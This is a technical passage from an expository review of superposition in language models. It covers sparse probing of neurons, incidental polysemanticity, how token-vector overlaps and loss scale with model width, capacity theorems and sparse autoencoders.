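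Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly. On 300 million tokens of ordinary text, however, the same neurons fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded both to "prime factors" and to the fragment "International Coven". Looking only at its strongest activations would have been misleading, because in a larger sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 were on a piece of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

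Three such neurons together could still identify "social security". Each fired for that phrase and many others, but few of the other phrases activated more than one of the three. If each neuron had an activation of 1 on every phrase it fired for, the activations would sum to 3 for "social security" and 1 for a phrase that activated only one neuron, so a cut-off of 2 would separate them. Real activations are less uniform, but their sum separated "social security" from nearly every other word pair in the sample. Gurnee and colleagues believed this to be the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model.

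Phrases like these suit superposition even better than the toy model's features do. Only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two of them are never active at the same position and opposite pairs would cause no errors. The phrases are also either present or absent, so one bias can cancel interference exactly, as it could not for the toy model's features of varying strength. For *n* on-or-off features that never coincide, Gurnee and colleagues give an exact solution in two dimensions. Space the directions evenly around a circle, with a squared length *α*² and a bias *b* that satisfy

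*α*²(1 − cos(2π/*n*)) = 1 and *b* = −*α*² cos(2π/*n*)

The output is then exactly 1 for the active feature and exactly 0 for its nearest neighbours, while the ReLU sets the negative values of the others to 0. With five features, *α*² is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45; with 100, they are about 507 and −506. A model that relied heavily on this method would therefore have large weights and large negative biases. In the Pythia models, this pattern was much stronger in roughly the first quarter of the layers than in the rest. I think this is suggestive at most, because the derivation concerns features stored in a narrow layer, not neurons that compute them, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that something else could produce the same weights.

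### Context neurons in middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues expected features that describe a whole passage, such as "this is French" or "this is Python code", to have dedicated neurons, free of interference from other features. Such features are relevant to almost every token in the passage, so they should be important enough to represent this way. The researchers found such neurons, mostly in the middle layers, and called them context neurons. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fired on the keyword "return" only when the surrounding code was in Go, although many programming languages use that keyword.

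To check that the model used these neurons, they fixed one neuron at zero and measured the change in loss, the model's error in predicting the next token. In the smallest model, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

It is hard to tell whether a context neuron is truly monosemantic. The French neuron also fired on French names in text that was not French, and many of the code neurons did not fire inside code comments. These exceptions seem compatible with a single, slightly unfamiliar feature. A rare second meaning would be a bigger problem, because a random sample of text would probably not contain it. The toy model gives a reason to worry about this, since a language rarely occurs together with most other features. A network could therefore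 let French share a neuron with, say, a rare feature of Python code with little interference.

### Larger models

Across the family, larger models needed fewer neurons on average to reach a given score, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from a few neurons as models grew. Detection of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, and for some of the simplest spelling features the smallest models had the sparsest codes.

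Gurnee and colleagues proposed two explanations. Larger models may learn features in order of usefulness, so that some features get a neuron only once a model is large enough. Larger models may also split a general feature into specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python and shouting online. No single neuron then matches the label "all capitals", so probing shows a less sparse code even if each new neuron responds to only one feature.

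Larger models have more neurons to search, which further weakens the comparison between sizes. The smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons in each of six layers, and the largest has 16,384 in each of 32. Gurnee and colleagues reported the best layer for each feature, and a best score tends to rise with the number of candidates even if the code is no sparser. The same concern applies to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), which uses sparse probes to compare model architectures on 58 concepts and keeps the best layer for each concept, and in some models the best block of neurons within that layer.

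### Agreement with the toy model

The results broadly fit the toy models. The same networks contain both shared neurons, which handle a huge set of individually rare phrases, and apparently dedicated neurons, which handle features that affect many predictions. Gurnee and colleagues also chose both kinds of feature on theoretical grounds before probing for them.

The toy model predicts that superposition depends on density at a given importance and on importance at a given density. The study doesn't test this, because nobody measured either quantity for the probed features. Compound words and context features also differ in ways other than rarity. They appear at different depths, compound words are either present or absent while evidence for French accumulates, and compound words are mutually exclusive. Any of these differences could explain why one group shares neurons and the other does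 not. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which uses a different toy model, adds that features of similar importance share neurons more often, and probe scores can't test that either. They also can't locate a sharp border like the one in the phase diagram, because that would require measuring how sharing changes with density.

### Other explanations for the same scores

A feature spread over several neurons is not necessarily in superposition. In the earlier example of two features at 45 degrees to two neurons, a probe with one neuron confuses the features, but a probe with two neurons separates them perfectly. The score rises with *k* even though there are as many neurons as features.

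To test whether features are arbitrarily rotated relative to the neurons, Gurnee and colleagues first compared the 50 neurons in a layer that best detected compound words with the 50 best of a set of random directions. The neurons did better, so the features are not arbitrarily rotated. But a rotation that mixes only two or three neurons would give the same result, because each feature would still lie close to a few neurons.

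The second step was to argue that models must have more features than neurons. GPT-3 can probably identify more people than it has neurons (about 5 million), and most names take several tokens. This is plausible, but it is an inference about what the model must contain, not a count of the features the probes found. Shi and colleagues ask for such a count. The whole study labelled somewhat more than 100 features, far fewer than the 2,048 neurons in the narrowest layer it examined.

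Composition, in which a label combines several features, is another reason a probe may need several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports, for gender and for whether a person is alive, so a probe for "living female soccer player" might need three neurons, one for each feature. For a label that is a union, such as "athlete", researchers can check which neurons fire together. If only one of the sport neurons fires for each athlete, the label covers several separate features. This check does not help with a label like "living female soccer player", because all three neurons fire at once.

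Every result of this kind therefore depends on the labels researchers chose. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises a related problem with measures of polysemanticity. A neuron that seems to respond to several concepts may be responding to one word form they share, as with the two meanings of "bank". The compound-word experiment guards against this because its negative examples contain the same words.

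### Polysemantic neurons by accident

The earlier point about chance in the starting weights comes from *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2023). They studied a network much like the 2022 toy model, but with at least as many hidden neurons as features. Each training example contained exactly one feature, and the loss included a penalty that favours hidden activations with few non-zero entries.

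The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, while the benefit of representing a feature pushes large weights up harder than small ones. Each feature therefore tends to end up on a single neuron, usually the one that started with the largest weight for it. Sometimes the same neuron starts with the largest weight for two features. If the two weights have opposite signs, the neuron can keep representing both features, because the ReLU at the output separates them and nothing in the loss pushes them onto different neurons. If the signs are the same, the features interfere and the neuron stops representing at least one of them.

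With *n* features and *m* neurons, there are about *n*²/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/*m* chance of sharing a leading neuron and an even chance of having opposite signs, so about *n*²/(4*m*) neurons should be polysemantic by accident. For 256 features, that is 64 neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula. Widening the layer to one neuron per feature would thus remove the need for superposition but not the accidental polysemantic neurons. Removing those would take a layer of roughly *n*² neurons.

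It is unclear how much of this happens in language models. Their training rarely uses such a penalty, as the post acknowledges, though other causes might produce the same winner-takes-all effect. A commenter predicted that accidental sharing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were often active together, and Lecomte's team replied that most unrelated features seldom are. The mechanism is a poor explanation for the compound-word neurons in particular. In the network Lecomte's team studied, a neuron ends up with at most two features, one for each sign. Pythia's neurons barely go below zero, so their sign cannot separate two features, and those in the early layers respond to far more than two phrases.

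### The neuron basis since 2025

More recent work has made single neurons look more useful than early findings of polysemanticity suggested. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They gave the model openings such as "The parents" and compared its scores for "are" and "is". They estimated each neuron's effect on that choice, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and fixed all the others at their average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller for the same quality.

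Earlier comparisons had favoured the latents partly because researchers measured the output of the MLP layer after its final matrix. That output has the coordinates of the residual stream and so no privileged basis. Using the activations just after the nonlinear function instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Individual neurons could also have large, specific effects. Arora and colleagues changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by rescaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23. But the neurons in a small circuit need not be monosemantic. In the compound-word code, for example, a few neurons are enough for any one phrase, yet each takes part in many others. The result is evidence that neurons can be useful units of analysis, but it doesn't show whether the model has more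 features than neurons.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent the mixing during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, in the sparsest models all but about one in a thousand. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages spreading a concept over many neurons. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss. A circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

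One unit in that circuit takes positive values after a double quotation mark and negative values after a single one. It could count as one feature, the type of quotation mark, or as two features stored as opposites in one dimension, so the number of features is unclear even in a circuit this small. Only some of the nodes the team checked were monosemantic across all the training data.

Gurnee and colleagues predicted in 2023 that attempts to remove superposition would probably either hide it or produce uncompetitive models. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights made models worse at prediction for a given total number of parameters, and concluded that such models were unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the best ones. This fits the prediction but does not show that removing superposition caused the loss, because sparse weights would discourage harmless mixing of neurons as much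 as superposition. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights individually, which was not true of the ordinary models it examined, including the smallest Pythia.

Ordinary models also have some neurons that correspond to a single concept. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) builds on earlier work that identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B by the tokens whose scores they raise. Some of these neurons raise the scores of words for one concept, and removing them impairs the model's ability to produce knowledge about that concept. A theoretical paper, *Complete or Sparse* (2026), offers a reason why such neurons exist. If the causes behind the data are sparse and activations cannot be negative, the optimal code can align single neurons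 with single causes.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in GPT-2, the neurons most active on one class of the IMDB dataset overlap by more than 60% with those most active on the other. This overlap is weak evidence about superposition, because the two classes are positive and negative film reviews, which differ in little besides sentiment.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares the most active neurons of a layer with transcoders, which are wider networks trained to reproduce what the layer computes using few active units. Transcoders consistently beat the neurons on the two-word phrases from Gurnee and colleagues' 2023 study. They had units for such phrases, while the neurons did not represent them monosemantically at all, except in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its neurons matched phrases in 20.1% of cases, far above what the paper predicts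 for any model that uses all its neurons on every input. The comparison was inconclusive for other kinds of feature, partly because a probe can score well on a concept that no single unit represents.

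## Overlap between token vectors, and how it shrinks with model width

Treating every token as a feature avoids the labelling that sparse probes require. A model's vocabulary is a fixed list, so researchers know how many features there are and can count how often each occurs. They can also read each feature's direction straight from the unembedding matrix, without training a sparse autoencoder. In 2025, three researchers at MIT used tokens in this way to test a modified toy model's prediction that the width-dependent part of a language model's loss shrinks in inverse proportion to its width. Width here is the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

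### Weak and strong superposition

The MIT network has the same form as the 2022 toy model, with *n* features and *m* dimensions. All features are equally important, but some occur more often than others. In most runs, one feature is active on average. The team controlled superposition with weight decay, which normally shrinks every weight a little at each training step.

With positive weight decay, the network kept roughly the *m* most frequent features, each with a vector of length near 1, while the other vectors shrank almost to zero. The team called this weak superposition. With negative weight decay, which works against this shrinking, every feature kept a vector of substantial length, although there were far more features than dimensions. The team called this strong superposition. The Anthropic team had varied superposition by changing the sparsity of the data. Varying weight decay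 instead leaves the data unchanged, so any difference in loss comes from how the network stores its features.

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network leaves out. Suppose the feature of rank *i* has frequency proportional to 1/*i<sup>α</sup>*, with *α* above 1. If *m* is the model width, the frequencies beyond rank *m* add up to roughly *m*<sup>−(*α*−1)</sup>. The loss is a power of the width only because the frequencies follow a power law, and the exponent of the loss depends on *α*.

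Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between features. The team trained networks with 10,240 features and widths *m* from 8 to 1,024. The loss fell as a power of 1/*m*, with an exponent of 1.01 when feature frequencies decayed exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they declined linearly. Making more features active at once raised the loss proportionally but did not change the exponent.

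When feature frequencies were very uneven (*α* above about 1.5), the loss fell faster than 1/*m*. The team conjectured that a network has room for about *m*²/2 vectors with small overlaps, and that the most frequent features fill this room while the others are crowded together. The crowded features would then contribute a loss of about *m*<sup>−2(*α*−1)</sup>, which falls faster than 1/*m* exactly when *α* exceeds 1.5.

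### Why squared overlaps fall as 1/*m*

The overlap of two vectors here means their dot product after scaling both to length 1. If we choose the axes so that the first vector lies along one axis, the overlap is a single coordinate of the second vector. The squares of the second vector's *m* coordinates add up to 1, so for random directions the squared overlap averages 1/*m*.

Careful arrangement cannot improve on this by much. Write all the dot products among *n* unit vectors in an *n* × *n* table. The diagonal entries are 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to *n*, and at most *m* of them are above zero because the vectors have only *m* dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when *m* eigenvalues equal *n*/*m*, giving *n*²/*m*. Subtracting the *n* diagonal ones and dividing by the other *n*(*n* − 1) entries gives the smallest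 possible mean squared overlap:

(*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))

When *n* is much larger than *m*, this expression is close to 1/*m*. Its square root is the Welch–Rankin formula, which therefore limits the average overlap as well as the largest.

For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the minimum mean squared overlap is 45,904 / (4,096 × 49,999), or 0.000224, so the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.0150. Random vectors give 1/64, or 0.0156, so even a perfect arrangement has only 4% less overlap. An average overlap near 1/√*m* shows that the vectors are spread out and that there are too many for all of them to be at right angles. It hardly distinguishes a trained arrangement from the random one a model has before training.

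### Four families of language models

To connect overlap with a language model's loss, the MIT team considered a final activation vector that points exactly along the correct token's row of the unembedding matrix. Every other token then gets a score proportional to its overlap with that row. The effects of small positive and negative overlaps nearly cancel, but the model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, so raising a wrong token's score adds more to its probability than lowering the score by the same amount removes. The remaining effect on the loss is proportional to the mean squared overlap, and so to 1/*m*. This derivation ignores any errors the model makes in working out which token should come next.

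The team examined open models from four families: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), GPT-2 (four sizes) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). In every model, the vocabulary was far larger than the width and all the token vectors had clearly non-zero length, so the team concluded that language models are in strong superposition. The token vectors' mean squared overlaps roughly followed 1/*m*, but the team did not fit a line because the values were so scattered.

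They then measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted

*L* = *C*/*m<sup>a</sup>* + constant

with one *C* and one exponent *a* for all models, and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of family and text collection. The constant stands for uncertainty in language that no width can remove. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04.

The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, gives a second estimate of the exponent for width. The law describes how loss falls as parameter count and training data grow. A later replication put the exponent for parameter count at 0.35 ± 0.02. Parameter count in the Chinchilla models grows as width to the power of about 2.52, so the exponent for width is 0.35 × 2.52, or 0.88 ± 0.06.

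The two estimates agree with each other and are close to the predicted value of 1, though the first is below 1 by more than twice its stated error. The estimated exponents also depend on the fitted constants. If a model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 when its width doubles, a constant of 2.0 implies an exponent of 1, while a constant of 1.5 implies 0.58. Measurements at many widths narrow the range of possible constants but don't remove the trade-off between constant and exponent.

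### What the test could have ruled out

The loss measurements can distinguish strong from weak superposition. The team found that token frequency falls roughly as 1/rank in samples of a million tokens, so *α* is about 1. At that value, the toy model's loss under weak superposition is proportional to 1 − ln *m*/ln *n*. For 50,000 tokens, widening a model from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions would then cut the width-dependent loss by 36%. Under strong superposition, the predicted cut is 75%, and the fitted exponent of 0.91 implies about 72%.

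The lengths of the token vectors had already ruled out weak superposition, but that result was almost inevitable. A token with a zero-length vector would always get a score of zero, so the model could never raise its score in response to the text. A model that can favour each of 50,000 tokens in the right context therefore needs 50,000 non-zero vectors, however few dimensions it has. The team did not study why language models end up in strong superposition, but suggested that the form of the training loss or the rarity of each token might be responsible.

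An exponent near 1 could also have other causes. In these families, wider models are also deeper and have many more parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width. The MIT team split the size-dependent loss into a width part and a depth part, and argued that the total would still fall as about 1/*m* if the two parts were similar in size or the width part was larger, but they did not measure the parts separately. An earlier toy model of scaling also gives 1/*m*, by averaging many noisy parameters that do the same job. The MIT team thought this explanation applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need, which may exclude language models.

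Token vectors could have overlapped much more than random ones, and in many models they do. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the overlaps between rows of the embedding matrix in 45 open models. For each, Guha took the mean of the overlaps plus two standard deviations, which would be 2/√*m* for random vectors:

| Model | Width | Random vectors | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 896 | 0.067 | 0.360 |
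| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8,192 | 0.022 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.031 | 0.055 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.016 | 0.048 |

The models fell into two groups, one with values above 0.2 and the other with values below 0.1. Most models in the first group are small, and nearly all use the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them. If Qwen 2.5 0.5B is one of these, its unembedding rows have a mean squared overlap at least 23 times that of random vectors, however the figure of 0.360 divides between mean and spread. An overlap that large is hard to describe as 1/*m*, and the Qwen family is one of the four in the MIT sample.

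The three Llama models depart less from the prediction. Quadrupling the width from 4,096 to 16,384 should halve the overlap, but it fell only from 0.055 to 0.048. These models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the MIT result for unembedding rows could hold even though embedding rows behave differently. Guha found that the two vectors for the same token are nearly at right angles in models with separate matrices.

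Some of the excess overlap is probably useful to the model. Guha's most similar pairs are often variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". The MIT team pointed out that placing the vectors for "cats" and "dogs" closer together can also help a language model, since either word can follow "I like". An average over all pairs can't separate this useful overlap from overlap caused by crowding alone.

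The largest overlap would distinguish a good packing from a random one much better than the average does. Guha trained sets of vectors to minimise their largest overlap, then fitted formulas to these and to random sets. For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, slightly beyond the range tested, the formulas give a largest overlap of about 0.03 for the optimised set and 0.09 for the best of 1,000 random sets. In a real vocabulary, however, the largest overlaps are between related tokens like "cat" and "Cat". The spread of the overlaps could also help distinguish good packings from random ones. In the MIT toy networks with similar feature frequencies, the squared overlaps varied much less than among random vectors. For language models, the MIT team used the spread only to calculate the mean square.

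### How many features a layer can store and read back

Small overlaps are useful only if the model can still tell which features are active. For this purpose the number of active features matters more than the number of stored ones. The Anthropic team's 2022 bound came from compressed sensing, where recovering a list of *n* numbers with at most *k* non-zero entries takes a width of order *k* log(*n*/*k*). If *k* stayed fixed, the number of features could grow exponentially with width. In the toy model, however, *k* is about *pn* at a density of *p*, so it grows along with *n*. The minimum width is then of order

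*n* *p* log(1/*p*)

The number of features can therefore grow at most in proportion to width, at a rate that depends on their sparsity. Ignoring the unknown constant, the limit is about 22 features per dimension at a density of 0.01 and 145 at 0.001. This is an upper bound for any recovery method, and the toy model's own readout is much more limited.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves how much more width a model needs if it can read features only with dot products. If the error in every reading must stay below some tolerance *ε* for every possible set of *k* active features, some set will contain features that all interfere with a reading in the same direction, so each overlap must be smaller than about *ε*/*k*. Fitting *n* directions with such small overlaps takes a width of order (*k*/*ε*)² log *n*. The dot-product restriction therefore raises the required width from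 roughly *k* to roughly *k*², and the paper proves that no choice of readout vectors does much better. Adding a bias and an activation function to each readout barely helps.

Most sets of features are less hostile than the worst one. If the overlaps have random signs, *k* of them partly cancel, and their sum typically grows as √(*k*/*m*) instead of *k*/√*m*. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a bound for this case. Without noise, all *n* readings are within *ε* of their true values, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, if

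*m* ≥ (2*k*/*ε*²) ln(2*n*/*δ*)

With 4,096 dimensions, 50,000 features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this allows 31 active features. With a million features, it still allows 26. The worst-case argument, which covers every possible set of active features, guarantees only about five for random directions, whose largest overlap is nearly 0.1.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues ask for less, since they need to identify only which features are active, and they assume that every feature is either fully on or off. A weakly active feature could otherwise vanish when the bias removes interference. Their results concern the toy model's own readout, and the table sets them beside the others:

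| Result | Active sets covered | Largest *k*, up to constants | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | Every set | *m*/log(*n*/*k*) | Any method of recovery, exact values |
| *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* | Every set | √(*m*/log *n*) | Dot products only, strengths of at most 1, fixed tolerance |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Random sets | *m*/log *n* | Features on or off, directions evenly spread with small overlaps |
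| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Every set | √*m* | Features on or off, all pairs overlapping by the same amount |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Every set | √(*m*/log *n*) | Features on or off, random directions |
| Vompa | One set, fixed in advance | *m*/log *n* | Random directions, strengths of at most 1, limited noise |

Vompa argues that the result for a fixed set describes normal operation, since a network processes one input at a time. This is reasonable if the directions the network gave its features don't depend on which features are active together. Training on real text probably creates such a dependence, because some features regularly occur together. Interference between these features could then be better or worse than chance, depending on whether their overlaps help or harm the prediction.

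The theorems also raise the question of whether overlaps between token vectors are the right quantity to measure. Accurate reading requires the direction used to read each feature to be nearly perpendicular to the directions used to write the others, but the writing directions may overlap heavily with one another, and the reading directions may also overlap. The rows of the unembedding matrix are reading directions, applied to the final layer's output. The MIT derivation connects overlaps between rows to loss by assuming that this output points along the correct row, which the training objective does not require.

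### Whether superposition disappears with scale

The Anthropic team asked in 2022 whether superposition would eventually disappear as models grow. For tokens, the answer depends on vocabulary size and model width. Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, or about eight tokens per dimension. A model with the same vocabulary and a width of 32,000 could give each token its own dimension. The MIT team noted that if tokens are the only features that matter, the width-dependent loss should stop following a power law and vanish at that width.

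Width, however, grows slowly with parameter count. If parameters increase as width to the power 2.52, as in the Chinchilla models, doubling the width takes nearly six times as many parameters. At that rate, a version of Llama 2 7B as wide as its vocabulary would need about 180 times as many parameters, or more than a trillion. Developers can also change the vocabulary size when they design a new tokeniser, so the width at which token vectors no longer have to overlap is partly their choice.

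The number of other features probably grows with model size, because larger models represent more people and more unusual phrases. Each added feature is likely to be rarer than those already stored. The 2022 bound allows more features per dimension as density falls, so the ratio of features to dimensions could rise while the ratio of tokens to dimensions falls. The average overlap between two random directions would shrink with width either way, so it is a poor measure of how many features a model holds. The MIT team treated the vocabulary as a lower bound on the number of independent things in language, and expected that the power law might continue well past it.

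Tokens also differ from the features in the capacity theorems. Only one token comes next, whereas a middle layer may represent the language, topic, syntax and sentiment of a passage at the same time. Tokens therefore resemble the features for compound words in early layers, which exclude one another and are easy to pack. Token vectors may also be mixtures of several features. Guha suggests that the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are similar because both have a component along a shared "animal" direction, which would make "animal" one of the model's features.

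## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of circular evidence

A language model's vocabulary doesn't list features such as an "animal" direction that "cat" and "dog" might share. To find such features, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a few active units, or latents, at a time. Researchers hope that each latent matches one feature. Much of the best-known evidence for superposition in language models consists of latents that people can interpret, but the method already assumes superposition.

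### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher runs the language model on a large amount of text and records the activation vector *x* at one layer for every token. For each latent *j*, the SAE's encoder takes the dot product of *x* with a learned direction *e<sub>j</sub>*, adds a constant and applies a ReLU:

*z<sub>j</sub>* = ReLU(*e<sub>j</sub>* · *x* + *c<sub>j</sub>*)

The decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction per latent, weighted by the latent's activation:

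*x′* = *b* + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *z<sub>j</sub>* *d<sub>j</sub>*

If a latent matches a feature, *d<sub>j</sub>* estimates the feature direction. Training reduces

|*x* − *x′*|² + *λ* Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *z<sub>j</sub>* |*d<sub>j</sub>*|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents, so most latents stay at zero on any given token. Including the length of *d<sub>j</sub>* prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

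The penalty also weakens the latents that remain active. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest activations on each token. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measured the difference on a toy network by freezing the choice of active latents and adjusting only their strengths to minimise the error. The strengths rose by 22.5% on average in the SAE with a penalty and hardly changed in the TopK SAE.

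The researcher also chooses the number of latents. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a team at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the smallest SAE's latents and 65% of the largest SAE's latents never activated.

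### What the method takes from the toy model

The decoder's formula is the toy model's formula for an activation vector, with latents in place of features. It builds in the assumptions that activations are sums of fixed directions, that few directions are active at once and, in practice, that there are more directions than dimensions. The Anthropic team described this kind of method as the natural approach for anyone who believes the linear representation and superposition hypotheses. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) presents the path from hypothesis to toy experiment to practical tool as a model for other research.

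The encoder adds its own assumptions. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a feature only if a flat boundary separates that feature from everything else. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding conditions for three common types of SAE, including JumpReLU, which also sets activations below a learned threshold to zero.

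| Type of SAE | Where a latent is active | Features without a flat boundary | Features that need different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Cannot isolate them | Can handle them |
| TopK | Cone-like regions around certain directions | Can isolate them if their angles differ | Cannot handle them, because *k* is fixed |

Real models seem to break both conditions. Some features depend on the length of the activation vector as well as its direction, and the days of the week need two dimensions while other features need one. Hindupur and colleagues report that SAEs missed features that violated their type's conditions, in both artificial data and real activations. They also designed a new type, SpaDE, that recovered features the others had missed. Different types of SAE may therefore find different features in the same layer. All the standard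 types still look for directions, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out, so they are a poor way to test whether features are directions.

### The circularity argument

The argument against SAEs as evidence for superposition begins with the number of latents, which the researcher chooses before training. An SAE can have 34 million latents regardless of how many features the data contain. The SAEs in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* had 128 latents, though the toy network they were trained on stored only 22 features in 8 dimensions. The number of latents also depends on how finely the researcher wants to divide concepts. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a single latent for scientists that splits, in a larger SAE, into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

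The sparsity penalty rewards extra latents even when there is no superposition. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents exactly two features, the formality of a text and its friendliness, at right angles. Both follow a bell curve from strongly negative to strongly positive. Latents can't be negative, so a simple SAE would have four, one for each end of each feature. To rebuild a vector of length 1 halfway between two of these directions, both latents need an activation of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. If six latents are spaced evenly around the plane, the total for a halfway vector falls to 1.15, and with twelve it falls to 1.04. A one-layer encoder can only approximate these ideal activations, but the penalty still favors more latents.

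People could interpret the extra latents too. One of the six would respond to warm, fairly formal texts such as thank-you letters, and another to cold, formal ones such as legal threats. An SAE can therefore produce more sparse, interpretable latents than the layer has dimensions, whether or not the layer is in superposition. Finding such latents is weak evidence of superposition unless they have some further property that superposition would explain and a simpler account would not.

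### SAEs on random transformers

One way to test what interpretable latents show is to train SAEs on untrained models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions, one with all its weights randomized, one with everything except the trained token embeddings randomized, and one from before training began. As another control, they ran the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by new random noise every time the token occurred.

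Their SAEs had 64 latents for every dimension and allowed 32 to be active. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) wrote a description of the text that activated the latent. It then used the description to judge whether marks on tokens in new passages were in the right places. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Measures of reconstruction quality were also broadly similar for these two versions. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower.

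The latents differed between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens contributed to each latent's activation. In trained models, this number increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models, most latents remained tied to one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to describe, which may explain the high scores.

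The SAEs found real structure in the random models. A random transformer gives each of about 50,000 tokens its own vector in far fewer dimensions, and only one token occupies each position. If tokens count as features, this is superposition, and latents that respond to single tokens recover it correctly. Because this superposition results from the vocabulary size and the model's width, not from anything the model has learned, high interpretability scores can't show that training produced superposition.

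Heap and colleagues considered two reasons why random layers look sparse. Language is itself sparse, since a given concept appears in few places, and random layers may preserve this sparsity. They may also add to it. In artificial data, SAEs could reconstruct inputs in superposition much more sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, but the difference was much smaller after both had passed through a random two-layer network. How sparsely an SAE can reconstruct a layer may therefore not be a direct test for superposition, because untrained layers seem able to produce much the same result from noise.

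### SAEs with random latents

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder directions in another. In a third, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above.

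| Version | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Causal editing score (BatchTopK, a variant of TopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The causal editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject and leave others alone. For example, an edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. Korznikov and colleagues also compared the descriptions of latents, and the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 for interpretability, while the version with the restricted decoder scored 0.88.

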